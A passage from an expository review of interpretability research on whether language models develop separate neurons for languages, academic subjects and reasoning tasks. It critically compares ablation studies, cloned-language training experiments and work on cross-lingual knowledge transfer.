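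The researchers in the script study repeated the change-of-script experiment with sparse-autoencoder features and again found low similarity. It stayed flat through the layers of Llama 3.2 1B, whereas the neurons' similarity rose to about 0.3 near the middle. The separation between scripts is therefore not just a result of studying single neurons. However, an autoencoder can miss features that are rare in its training text, so a Hindi feature shared between scripts could still exist.

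Features also help show that script can't be the whole explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B. A feature qualified if it was active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of passages in one language, and less than half as often in any of the other 14. German, French and Spanish had features of their own despite sharing an alphabet. Again with the exception of English, suppressing a language's features mainly raised perplexity in that language, and affected the others less than suppressing LAPE neurons had.

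Another language model generated descriptions of these features from the text that activated them most. The descriptions suggest that many features respond to characteristic pieces of a language, including suffixes and common function words in early layers, and phrases and sentence patterns in later layers. One Turkish feature was also active on verb endings in Romance languages, and one Japanese feature was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words. A feature can thus pass a strict test for belonging to one language while responding to a pattern that also occurs in an unrelated one.

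## Languages compared with academic subjects

Academic subjects can help show whether selective neurons depend on separate tokens or separate documents, because biology and law share most of their tokens but few documents. Armstrong and colleagues used the same method to look for neurons selective for subjects and for languages. They found thousands strongly selective for a language or for program code, and none for a subject. Other recent studies do report separate neurons for different fields and tasks, even within English.

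### Eight domains in three models

The three models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, all in versions that their developers had trained further to follow instructions. Together they have 939,008 neurons. The texts came from standard test collections:

| Domain | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Quantitative reasoning | Exam questions in mathematics, physics, formal logic and related subjects |
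| Biomedical | Exam questions in anatomy, biology, chemistry, clinical knowledge and related subjects |
| Humanities and social sciences | Exam questions in history, law, philosophy, economics and related subjects |
| Elementary science | School science questions from two other tests |
| English | Wikipedia articles |
| Code | Short Python problems |
| Spanish and Chinese | Sentences from a collection of translations |

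The researchers treated the four subjects as one experiment and the other four domains as another. In each, they took these steps:

1. Average every neuron's activation on each domain, ignoring sign.
2. Set aside the 0.1% of neurons that are most active overall, because removing them harms every domain.
3. Compute each remaining neuron's share for each domain, out of its total over all four.
4. Take the 2% of neurons with the highest shares for a domain and set them to zero.
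5. Measure the damage to all four domains and subtract the damage from removing a random set of the same size.

A neuron counts as strongly selective if its share for one domain reaches 0.60, which requires it to be 4.5 times as active on that domain as its average across the other three.

For the subjects, the researchers averaged activations over the question alone, without the answer options. In a pilot that included the options, the activations grouped by the letter the model was about to choose instead of by the content of the question.

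| Result | Subjects | Languages and code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons with a share above 0.60 | None | 1.14% in Qwen, 0.65% in Llama, 0.84% in Mistral |
| Average damage to the set's own domain | 12 to 18 percentage points of accuracy | 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats of loss |
| Average damage to the other domains | 3 to 8 percentage points of accuracy | −0.012, −0.060 and 0.006 nats of loss |
| Largest overlap between two sets | 1.6% | 0.3% |

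A nat is the unit of loss when the loss uses the natural logarithm. An increase of 1.82 nats cuts the typical probability of the correct token to about a sixth, and 3.37 nats cuts it to about a thirtieth. The largest effect was on Chinese in Mistral, where removing the Chinese set raised the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese and only 0.013 nats on English. The top 0.5% of neurons (2,293) alone accounted for 6.09 nats.

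The models do represent the academic subject of a question, since a linear probe identified it from their activations more than 85% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a model can encode a domain without having separate neurons for it, and that selective neurons form "where and only where training data was modular at the token level". This is their granularity principle, which generalizes the token version of partitioned updates. It predicts separate neurons for Chinese and English but not for biology and law.

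### The subject results are not flat

The damage matrices for subjects have a weak diagonal, although Armstrong and colleagues describe them as flat. Removing a subject's neurons lowered that subject's score by 12 to 18 points more than removing random neurons did, and lowered the other subjects' scores by 3 to 8 points. Armstrong and colleagues report that the ratio between the two averages never exceeds 2.4. That limit can't be right if the ranges are, because the model with the least damage to other subjects, 3.1 points, must have a ratio of at least 3.9.

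Removing the elementary-science set of neurons hurt performance in all four subjects, which the researchers attribute to the everyday vocabulary in that subject's questions. For the other three sets, they describe the damage to the matching subject and to the other subjects as similar in size.

The 0.60 threshold does not explain the difference in damage between languages and subjects. Each ablated set was the top 2% for its domain, whether or not its neurons passed the threshold. The four language and code sets together make up nearly 8% of a model's neurons, while at most 1.14% of neurons have a share above 0.60. So on average, at least six in seven neurons in these sets were also below the threshold.

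The small overlap between sets is also weak evidence. Two random sets that each contain 2% of the neurons would have an overlap of about 1% by the same measure (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either). The language sets overlap less than that, but so do all the subject sets except biomedical and elementary science. The method makes low overlap almost inevitable because a neuron's four shares add up to 1, so a high share for one domain leaves little for the others.

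### What an average activation misses

A share based on average activation makes languages easier to detect than subjects. Nearly every token of a Chinese passage is recognisably Chinese, but a biology question contains many words that could appear anywhere. Consider two invented neurons:

| Neuron | Activation on its own tokens | Activation elsewhere | Average on its domain | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
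| Chinese | 5 on every Chinese token | 1 | 5.0 | 0.63 |
| Biology | 20 on technical terms, a tenth of the tokens in biology questions | 1 | 2.9 | 0.49 |

The biology neuron responds much more sharply to its own tokens, but only the Chinese neuron passes the threshold.

Broad categories have a similar effect. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on law questions and 1 on everything else. If law were a category of its own, the neuron's share would be 0.63. But if law makes up a sixth of the questions in the humanities and social sciences, the neuron's average for that category is 1.67 and its share is 0.36. In the experiment, 99% of neurons had no share above 0.388 for any subject, so the method could have missed neurons like this one. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that finer categories might reveal structure that their four miss.

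The type of text also matters. The text for all four subjects comes from exam questions, while the English comes from an encyclopedia, the code from programming exercises, and the Spanish and Chinese from translations. Some of the "English" neurons may therefore respond to encyclopedic prose, much as a neuron found by Gurnee and colleagues responds to patents. Genre can't explain everything, because Spanish and Chinese came from the same collection and still had separate sets of neurons. The samples were also small. Each language had 96 passages of 512 tokens, or about 49,000 tokens, whereas Tang and colleagues used 100 million per language. Armstrong and colleagues do not mention testing the neurons on passages other than the ones used to select them.

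The damage scores are not comparable either. The researchers measured damage to languages by the loss on every token, and damage to subjects by whether the model chose the right answer. An ablation can raise the loss but barely change accuracy, as with LAPE's neurons in LLaMA-2. A fair comparison would require removing the biology neurons and measuring the loss on biology textbooks.

### The missing evidence about training data

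The granularity principle is a claim about training data, but Armstrong and colleagues compared finished models and inferred the cause. They didn't change the training data or measure how much the domains overlap in it. Languages and subjects differ in many ways besides their tokens. Changing the language alters grammar, spelling and nearly every output token, while changing the subject mostly alters content words and the knowledge the model needs.

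One result does suggest a connection with tokens. In all three models, the Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers, where the model turns its internal representation into a choice of token. The English and code neurons were spread more evenly. A late concentration would make sense if a language's neurons mainly helped produce that language's tokens. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that instruction training removed an earlier concentration near the input, but BLOOM, which had no such training, also lacks a concentration there.

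They also report that damage to a set's own domain grows with the size of the model. But they tested only one model of each size, and the models came from three different developers, so differences in training text could equally explain the trend. The preprint is also evidently unfinished. One reference has a placeholder for a title, and the share of the maximum damage attributed to the top 2% of neurons is 94% in the introduction but 72% in the results.

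### Code neurons and arithmetic

The same researchers tested whether the language and code sets matter for arithmetic. They gave each model 150 English word problems from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and measured the percentage it solved.

| Neurons set to zero | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random set | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
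| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Removing the code neurons lowered scores on the math problems by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did, although the problems contain no code. Removing the English neurons made little difference except in Llama. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning relies on the code neurons but not on the English ones.

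With 150 problems, the standard error of a difference between two rows is about 4 or 5 points. The effect of removing the code neurons is more than three times as large in every model, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of problems. The baseline is less reliable because the researchers drew only one random set of neurons per model. In Qwen, removing that set apparently improved accuracy by 5.3 points. Removing the code neurons lowered Qwen's accuracy by 17.3 points relative to this baseline, but by 12.0 points relative to the intact model. Subtracting the higher baseline therefore makes the effect larger, although the researchers say it makes the Qwen results conservative.

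The Chinese results do not support Armstrong and colleagues' explanation based on training data. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered Llama's score by 10.0 points and Qwen's by 1.3, and left Mistral's unchanged. They attribute these differences to how much Chinese mathematics each model presumably saw in training, but they have no figures for it. Qwen probably saw the most, since its developer, Alibaba, is Chinese. If so, Qwen's score should have fallen the most.

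The link between code and arithmetic also fits awkwardly with the granularity principle. If code neurons form because code has its own tokens, they should matter mainly for text with those tokens. Shared tokens could partly explain the link, since worked solutions contain digits and symbols, which are more common in Python than in encyclopedia articles. Another possible explanation is shared computation, since running a short program and solving a word problem both require tracking values from step to step.

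### Forty-six tasks in six models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that code and arithmetic share neurons. The researchers tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four groups: English grammar and word meaning, formal reasoning, physical reasoning, and social reasoning. Formal reasoning included logic, predicting the output of Python code, and arithmetic, some of it in words instead of digits.

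Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" requires *are*, while "The key on the table" requires *is*. The researchers scored each neuron by

*score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient*

where the gradient measures how strongly the neuron's activation affects the model's preference for the right answer over the alternative one. A neuron that responds equally to both prompts scores zero, however active it is. This removes much of what all English prompts have in common, which an average activation would include.

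The top 0.1% of neurons for each task overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks from the same group, compared with 3.0% between tasks from different groups. Clustering the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four groups.

They tested the neurons by replacing their activations with those from the alternative prompt, then measuring accuracy on a different task. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

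| Group that supplied the neurons | Fall on other tasks in the group | Fall on tasks in other groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar and word meaning | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The physical and social tasks challenge the granularity principle most directly. Both use ordinary English sentences, such as a description of an object dropped into water or of someone who has just won a competition. If selective neurons formed only where training data differed in its tokens, these tasks should share most of their neurons. However, the result for social reasoning was not statistically significant, and the separation is a matter of degree. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 12.9% share about 23% of their neurons, so even tasks from the same group rely mostly on different ones.

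The separation also depends on the cutoff. Overlap within groups was 5.4 times as high as overlap between groups for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times as high for the top 5%. Armstrong and colleagues removed 2%, which is 20 times the share that Han and colleagues used for their main results. In a set that large, a few neurons specific to biology could be lost among thousands of general ones.

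The size of the effect also depends on the intervention. Replacing an activation with its value from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, which is more disruptive than removing the neuron's contribution. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, setting the formal-reasoning neurons to zero lowered performance on other formal tasks by 6.2 points, compared with 32.9 for replacement. Zeroing the social-reasoning neurons lowered performance on other social tasks by only 1.5 points, and on tasks in other groups by 0.6.

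Tasks within a group also share vocabulary and, in some cases, a template. Seven of the nine physical tasks begin with the same question and two worked examples. To check whether wording explained the groups, Han and colleagues ran the tasks on GPT-2, an older model that can't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated grammar from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. A model that fails at a task may also make little use of the template, so this check can't fully rule out an effect of format. The researchers also controlled for similarity in meaning between prompts, but it did not account for all of the overlap.

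Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons keep skills that are needed at the same time from interfering with one another. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, for example, a model may have to reason about motives, a bullet's path and the logic of the clues all at once. This is nearly the opposite of the partitioned-updates explanation, in which modularity arises because skills are rarely needed together. Han and colleagues did not test their idea, but it agrees with the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, in which features that occurred together got perpendicular directions when there was room. If the separation is real, it also arose without the explicit energy penalty that the theory of Dorrell and colleagues relies on.

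### Neurons for law

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied seven models on three tests of law, covering China, the United States and Switzerland, and on four other tests, covering mathematics, medicine, everyday physical knowledge and translation. They scored each neuron, including units in the attention parts of the models, by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the probability of the correct answer and averaging the result over training questions. They then set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero on new questions.

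Removing the neurons chosen for a test nearly always reduced the score on that test to almost zero. For example, Qwen3-8B scored 64.5% on the Chinese law test when intact, 59.9% without a random set of neurons and 0% without the chosen set. A model that had only lost its knowledge of law would still get some multiple-choice answers right by chance, so the ablation probably left Qwen3-8B unable to produce an answer in the required form.

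In three of the models, removing a set of neurons mostly damaged performance on the test used to identify them. In the two Qwen models, scores on nearly every test collapsed whichever set the researchers removed. They then identified the neurons shared by all seven sets, which in Llama 3.1 8B made up 2,055 of the 5,570 in each set. When they excluded these shared neurons from the ablation, the damage was confined to one test in the other models too.

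This is evidence for neurons specific to a particular test, not to law in general. If a model had a set of legal neurons, removing those for Chinese law should also hurt its performance on American and Swiss law. Onami and colleagues found only a "weak tendency" toward this, and only in the three models where the damage was already mostly confined to the targeted test. The legal sets overlapped with one another more than with most other sets, but in several models they also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and physical knowledge.

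The three legal tests use different languages, though (Chinese for one, English for another, and English and German for the third), so a weak connection between them doesn't rule out legal neurons within one language. The results again depend on the cutoff. Removing the top 1% of neurons reduced performance to nearly zero on all the tests. When only the top 0.3% were removed, the damage was confined to a single test in only some cases.

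### Neurons inside mixture-of-experts models

Some recent models, known as mixture-of-experts models, divide each feed-forward layer into many smaller networks called experts. A component called a router selects a few experts for each token. Researchers disagree about whether the router responds to subjects or mainly to individual tokens, so the design may not give different subjects separate experts.

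Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at the neurons within the experts of six such models. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output:

*importance = √(Σ (p a)²) × length of v*

Here *a* is the neuron's activation, *p* is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert, *v* is the neuron's vector of outgoing weights, and the sum runs over all tokens. The texts covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. For each category, the researchers compared the top neurons from two separate samples of 64 documents.

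Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of their top neurons (the top 6.25% in each layer), depending on the model. Samples of different kinds shared 15–24%, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. Within each expert, two samples of the same kind also shared far more neurons than random selection from the same experts would produce, so the router's choice of experts does not fully explain the difference.

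These averages include Chinese and code, which Armstrong and colleagues would expect to be separate, so they don't show how separate mathematics is from medicine. Another analysis is more relevant to the granularity principle. When Zhou and colleagues considered only tokens that occur in every kind of text, most of the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained. The neurons evidently respond to context as well as to the current token. Attention can supply that context, and must do so for the Go neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found.

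The format of a task also affected which neurons were important. Averaged over four cutoffs, multiple-choice questions and free-form text on the same kind of content shared only 35% of their top neurons, while two samples in the same format shared 61–67%. Some apparent specialisation by subject in other studies could therefore be specialisation by format. The four subjects in the study by Armstrong and colleagues all used multiple-choice questions, which may have made the subjects' neurons look more alike.

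In a pruning experiment, Zhou and colleagues deleted half of the neurons in the experts of Qwen3-30B, keeping those with the highest importance across eleven sets of text. The model then solved only 4% of the problems on a Python test. When they chose neurons using only the five sets that involved writing out answers, it solved 66.8%. The experiment doesn't show whether the neurons kept only in the second case were specific to code or to writing out answers in general.

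The separation appears early in training. In checkpoints taken after 20 billion tokens, neuron sets for the same kind of text already overlapped far more than sets for different kinds.

### An earlier comparison on equal terms

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) had already compared subjects and languages in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, first released in 2024. They used multiple-choice questions and the same score for both, which avoids a weakness in the comparison by Armstrong and colleagues. The six subjects were from high school and included biology, physics and geography. The languages were Arabic, English, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, and the language questions covered facts such as a person's birthplace.

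For each question, the researchers increased each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and added up the effect on the probability of the correct answer. They gave less weight to neurons that were important for many different questions and discarded the most common ones. In LLaMA-2 7B, this left an average of 12 to 17 neurons per question, depending on the subject or language. They then pooled the neurons from all the questions in each subject or language.

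Subjects shared more of these pooled neurons with one another than languages did. Setting a question's neurons to zero changed the probability of the correct answer 36 times as much for questions in the same language as for unrelated questions. For subjects, the ratio was 5.6. Setting random neurons to zero gave ratios of 1.0 for languages and 0.55 for subjects. Languages were therefore more separate than subjects, though subjects were still partly separate.

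Chen and colleagues nevertheless report "regions" for subjects in the middle layers and more scattered neurons for languages, which seems to be the opposite pattern. Their maps plot each neuron by its layer and its position within the layer. That position is arbitrary, because shuffling the neurons of a feed-forward layer along with their weights doesn't change what the model computes. The maps can therefore show which layers matter for a subject, but not whether its neurons form a separate group.

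### Fact or method

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in method. Armstrong and colleagues asked whether any neuron is active mainly for one subject, while Han and colleagues asked which neurons affect the answer to a particular kind of problem. A neuron can have the same average activation on physical and social problems and still affect only the answers to the physical ones. Armstrong and colleagues would count that neuron as shared, Han and colleagues would count it as specific, and both results would be correct.

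The studies also define domains differently. A broad category such as the humanities and social sciences can hide differences within it, while a single test such as an American law exam has its own format and style of question, which can make its neurons look more specialised than those for law as a whole. Results from both Han and colleagues and Onami and colleagues show that groups of neurons overlap more when the cutoff for selecting them is larger.

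The "only where" half of the granularity principle is still factually disputed. The separate neurons for physical and social reasoning, and the differences that Zhou and colleagues found on shared tokens, are evidence that a model can specialise without a difference in tokens. The weak diagonal for subjects in the study by Armstrong and colleagues is also evidence for this. All of these results would fit the more modest claim that separation is stronger and easier to find when two kinds of text use different tokens.

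None of the studies measured how often their domains appear in the same document. The document version of partitioned updates can explain some separation between mathematics and medicine, but it can't easily explain why subjects are so much less separate than languages, since different subjects, like different languages, mostly appear in separate documents. It also can't easily explain separation between physical and social reasoning, which any novel is likely to combine.

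## Copies of English that never meet in training

Cloned languages allow a cleaner test than real languages or academic subjects because the copies differ only in their tokens. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two copies of English that never appeared in the same training sequence. How much the models reused from one copy for the other still varied widely with the amount of text in each.

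### How to clone a language

A model receives each token as an index number. The researchers cloned English by doubling a vocabulary of about 16,000 tokens, giving every token a twin with its own number. If "dog" is token 500 in the first copy, it might be token 16,500 in the second. Each token starts training with its own random vector, so the model starts with no information linking a token to its twin.

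The researchers then randomly assigned each 512-token sequence from a collection of English books to one copy of English, so no sequence contained both copies or appeared in both. Passages from the same book could end up in different copies, so the copies were separated by sequence but not by book. They trained the standard model, which had 12 layers and 85 million parameters excluding the token vectors, on 1.2 billion tokens.

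To measure whether text in one copy helps with the other, Schäfer and colleagues trained models on various amounts of ordinary English and fitted a curve relating the amount of text to perplexity. They used the curve to compute

*token efficiency = tokens a single-language model needs for the same perplexity / tokens the model saw in that copy*

For example, a model trained on 120 million tokens from one copy reached a perplexity of 32.8 on that copy. A model trained only on English would need about 250 million tokens to match that, so the efficiency is 250/120, or 2.08. A value above 1 means training on the other copy helped, and a value below 1 means it hurt performance.

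| Training text | Tokens in the copy tested | Perplexity | Token efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One language | 1.2 billion | 21.9 | 1 |
| One language | 600 million | 25.3 | 1 |
| One language | 120 million | 48.4 | 1 |
| Two copies, 50/50 | 600 million | 26.1 | 0.89 |
| Two copies, 90/10, common copy | 1.08 billion | 22.5 | 1.00 |
| Two copies, 90/10, rarer copy | 120 million | 32.8 | 2.08 |
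| Ten copies, equal shares | 120 million | about 35.6 | about 1.7 |
| Ten copies, one with half the text, main copy | 600 million | 24.6 | 1.15 |
| Ten copies, one with half the text, other copies | 67 million | 33.4 | 3.56 |

### Even and uneven splits

With a 50/50 split, adding the second copy slightly hurt performance. The model reached a perplexity of 26.1 on each copy, compared with 25.3 for a model trained only on the same 600 million tokens. The vectors for twin tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.02, hardly more than random pairs of tokens. The researchers also gave the finished model the same passages in both copies and compared the resulting gradients, which had an average similarity of 0.07. Updates for the two copies were therefore almost perpendicular, as the partitioned-updates account requires.

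With a 90/10 split, the rarer copy's text was more than twice as useful for training, and the model did no worse on the common copy. Gradient similarity rose to 0.53 and twin-token similarity to 0.28. (The main text gives 0.28 for the 90/10 split, but an appendix gives it for 95/5.) After further training on language tasks in the common copy, models with more uneven splits also did better on the same tasks in the rarer copy.

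Co-occurrence within sequences and token overlap were both zero in both runs, so neither can explain the difference. The same two sets of tokens produced nearly perpendicular gradients in one run and well-aligned gradients in the other, which doesn't fit Armstrong and colleagues' argument that different tokens lead to separate updates. The prediction that clones use separate neurons fits the 50/50 run better, and the prediction that they share content neurons fits the 90/10 run better.

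Schäfer and colleagues did not look at individual neurons. Perpendicular gradients don't require separate neurons, and the vectors that pass between layers suggest that the 50/50 model wasn't completely divided. Its vectors for the same passage in the two copies had a similarity of 0.88 in the fourth layer and −0.21 in the last, compared with 0.96 and 0.11 in the 90/10 model. The 0.88 is hard to interpret, because vectors in the same layer often point in similar directions whatever the text, and the researchers give no figure for unrelated tokens.

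### Timing and the number of copies

An uneven split may help because the model learns to process the common copy first, and reusing that processing is then the quickest way to improve on the rarer one. Schäfer and colleagues did not test this directly, but they varied the order of the text. In one run, the first copy supplied 90% of the text for the first half of training and 10% for the second half, so the model saw equal amounts of both overall. It reached perplexities of 26.5 and 24.4, compared with 26.1 on both copies when the split was 50/50 throughout. With three times as much text, the uneven schedule was better for both copies (21.5 and 19.3, compared with 22.2).

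The two schedules use the same total amount of each copy, and the copies never co-occur in either, but the results differ. This is a problem for predicting modularity from a corpus alone.

Separating the copies completely in time removed the benefit. A model trained only on the first copy and then only on the second forgot the first almost entirely, and its perplexity on the second was 31.4, well above the 25.3 of a model never trained on the first. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had fallen by the second half of training, which may partly explain the poor result. Still, one copy seems to help the other only if the two alternate during training, though they need not share a sequence.

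A copy with little text of its own benefited from the others even when none was dominant. With ten copies in equal shares, each copy had 120 million tokens and an efficiency of about 1.7. The benefit was larger when the remaining text was all in one copy. In the 90/10 run, the rarer copy also had 120 million tokens, while the other had 1.08 billion. The rarer copy's efficiency was 2.08. When one of ten copies had half the text, the model did better on the other nine than in the equal run, although it was trained on only about half as much of each.

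Longer training widened the gap between even and uneven splits. Tripling the training text lowered the efficiency of the 50/50 run from 0.89 to 0.64, while doubling the text raised the efficiency of the rarer copy in the 90/10 run above 3. After 4.8 billion tokens, the 90/10 model had a lower perplexity on both copies than the 50/50 model, although it had seen only a fifth as much text in the rarer one. The same was true of a model with 303 million parameters, the largest that Schäfer and colleagues tested. It is unknown whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

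### English and French

Schäfer and colleagues repeated the experiment with English and French books, first keeping the two vocabularies separate and then merging the tokens common to both languages.

| Vocabularies | English/French split | Token efficiency for French | Gradient similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | 50/50 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Separate | 90/10 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Merged | 50/50 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
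| Merged | 90/10 | 1.27 | 0.14 |

French benefited from being the rarer language, but the gradients for the two languages were no more similar than with an even split, and the vectors between layers were not clearly more similar either. With merged vocabularies and longer training, the efficiency of the rarer language fell below 1, the opposite of the trend for clones. Using a larger model nearly doubled this efficiency. None of the uneven schedules beat the 50/50 split on both languages.

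The French runs provide little evidence that imbalanced training data explains what LLaMA-2's languages share, though about 90% of its training text was English. But merging the vocabularies did bring the gradients closer together.

### Shared tokens as anchors

Researchers use the word "anchor" for a token that two languages share, because it may pull the words around it into a common representation. The first experiments with clones suggested that anchors hardly matter. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019), K, Wang and colleagues studied BERT, an earlier kind of transformer from Google that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. They created "Fake-English" by adding a large constant to the code number of every character, and trained models on pairs of languages. They then taught each model to judge whether one sentence follows from another in one language,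 and tested it in the other.

Replacing English with Fake-English lowered accuracy in Spanish, Hindi and Russian by only 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points. A model trained on both versions of English scored 78.0% on the task in Fake-English and 77.5% in ordinary English. Shuffling the words during the first phase of training lowered accuracy far more, so K and colleagues concluded that similar structure matters more than shared tokens.

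Fake-English still shared some things with English. In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) pointed to the special tokens that mark sentence boundaries and hidden words, and to the vectors that encode each token's position. BERT's training also replaces some words with random ones from the whole vocabulary, which puts a few Fake-English tokens into English sentences. Dufter and Schütze trained very small models on the New Testament in English and in a clone of English, and changed these elements one at a time. They scored each model by averaging how often its vectors matched a word or sentence to its counterpart.

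| Change | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 |
| No random replacements | 0.68 |
| Separate special tokens | 0.66 |
| Separate position vectors | 0.30 |
| All three changes | 0.12 |
| Different halves of the text for each copy | 0.25 |
| Reversed word order in the clone | 0.01 |

So a model can align two copies that share no ordinary tokens, but it depends on other shared elements. Alignment also improves when both copies contain the same sentences, although the models trained on different halves fitted their text worse in general.

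Later work with GPT-style models gives shared tokens a larger role. In their 50/50 runs, Schäfer and colleagues found that leaving even a small part of the vocabulary in common clearly lowered perplexity. The most direct evidence comes from Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, who tested whether facts learned in one copy are available in the other. They inserted 2,048 invented facts into the training text, each of them 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each copy, and fitted

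*accuracy in copy A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B*

where *N_A* and *N_B* count how often the fact appeared in each copy. The ratio *β_B / β_A* gives the value of reading a fact in the other copy compared with reading it in the tested one. With two copies of English, the ratio was −2.6% in a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5% in one with 7 billion, both effectively zero. It stayed at zero even when the ordinary text was identical in both copies, the case in which range independence most clearly predicts shared content neurons.

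Gaber and colleagues then forced twin tokens to share part of their vectors. Sharing 20% of each vector raised the ratio to 8.6%, and sharing 50% raised it to 82.7%. The tokens also had to mean the same thing, since the ratio was again −2.6% when both copies used the same tokens but one had their meanings scrambled. Two languages could therefore use exactly the same tokens and share nothing else, so token overlap alone is too crude a measure.

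The same method partly helped with real languages. The ratio for English and Arabic in the smaller model was 0.9%. Replacing each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary, while keeping the Arabic word order and grammar, raised it to 12.6%. A shuffled dictionary raised it to only 3.0%. Most of the value of a fact still didn't transfer between the languages, so separate tokens can't be the only obstacle. Errors in the word-by-word dictionary may explain some of the remaining gap.

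These results are easier to reconcile with K and colleagues' if one distinguishes having similar structure from using the same neurons. In the models Gaber and colleagues trained on two copies of English, a linear transformation could largely align the two sets of token vectors, but twin tokens were not close to each other without it. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that models trained separately on single languages also develop representations that a rotation can align. Inserting a rotated English representation into a German model usually changed the German model's answer to the English model's. Two separate models share no neurons, so similar structure can't be evidence that two languages use the same ones.

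### Limited capacity as a cause of sharing

Dufter and Schütze proposed that a model shares representations across languages because it has too few parameters to learn each one separately. A much larger model scored 0.58, compared with 0.70 for the small one. When each language also had its own position vectors and special tokens, and training used no random replacements, the larger model scored 0.00 and the small one 0.12. These results fit the proposal, but the training text had only 228,000 words, so the larger model had far more parameters than it needed.

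K and colleagues had found nearly the reverse with more text. In their 12-layer models, the gap between accuracy in Fake-English and in Russian was 18.9 points with 4 million parameters, 13.3 with 133 million and 14.2 with 283 million. Very small models were worse at transferring what they had learned, but beyond a certain size extra parameters made little difference. Depth mattered more, and for a fixed number of parameters the gap fell from 21.6 points with one layer to 11.3 with 24.

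The runs with ten copies seem to support the capacity explanation, which Schäfer and colleagues suggest. But imbalance helped more in their largest model than in their standard one, which is hard to explain by a shortage of parameters.

In a broader test, *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) trained models of six sizes, from about 1 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to eight copies of English in equal shares. Most of these models saw far more text than they could absorb. The final loss rose with the number of copies at all six sizes, whereas the small models should have shared nearly everything across copies if a shortage of parameters were enough to force sharing.

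The copies weren't completely separate either. A model with 42 million parameters took 5.0 times as many steps to reach a given loss with eight copies as with one. Learning each copy independently would have taken about eight times as many. By Schäfer and colleagues' measure, the model's efficiency was 1.6, close to the 1.7 they found with ten copies.

A fully shared solution was available to these models. When Howe and Wingate gave twin tokens identical starting vectors and let them change freely, the model learned as efficiently as with a single language. Gaber and colleagues did the same with their invented facts and got a ratio of 78.6%, which was high but not complete because the twin vectors drifted apart during training. Ordinary training fails to find an arrangement that would save parameters, even when parameters are scarce.

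Evidence from real languages also suggests that scarce capacity is not the main cause of sharing. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) reports that a larger multilingual model had more closely aligned representations and fewer activations that depended on the language. *ATLAS* (2025) finds that adding languages to a model of fixed size mildly reduces performance, and that transfer between languages partly offsets the loss. Neither result rules out some effect of scarce capacity on sharing, but it clearly also makes languages compete.

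### Putting the copies in the same sequence

If rare co-occurrence keeps languages apart, raising it should bring them together. Howe and Wingate tested this by adding sequences that contained the same text twice, in two different copies of English. The models soon predicted the second half almost perfectly, so they had learned which tokens corresponded. Yet in the model with 1 billion parameters and two copies, the extra loss compared with a single language grew from 0.15 to 0.24 nats as the share of paired text increased.

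With eight copies, paired text helped, but only in large amounts. The extra loss stayed at 0.35 to 0.44 nats when pairs made up a quarter of the text or less, and fell to 0.19 to 0.24 nats when they made up half. Howe and Wingate have no firm explanation for why the number of copies matters so much, and they ran most of these experiments only once.

Mixing real languages was no more effective. Gaber and colleagues replaced words in the English and Arabic text with their translations, so that both languages appeared in the same sequence. They varied how many documents and words they changed, but the value of a fact in the other language reached only 2.2%, up from 0.9% without mixing.

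## Training without mixed-language documents

Mixing languages within training sequences mostly failed to increase sharing in the experiments of Howe and Wingate and of Gaber and colleagues. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues instead removed nearly every mixed-language document from ordinary web text and trained new models on the rest. If languages separate because they rarely share a document, removing the few shared documents should separate them further. The new models translated far worse, but they still represented sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages.

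### Foreign text in "English" corpora

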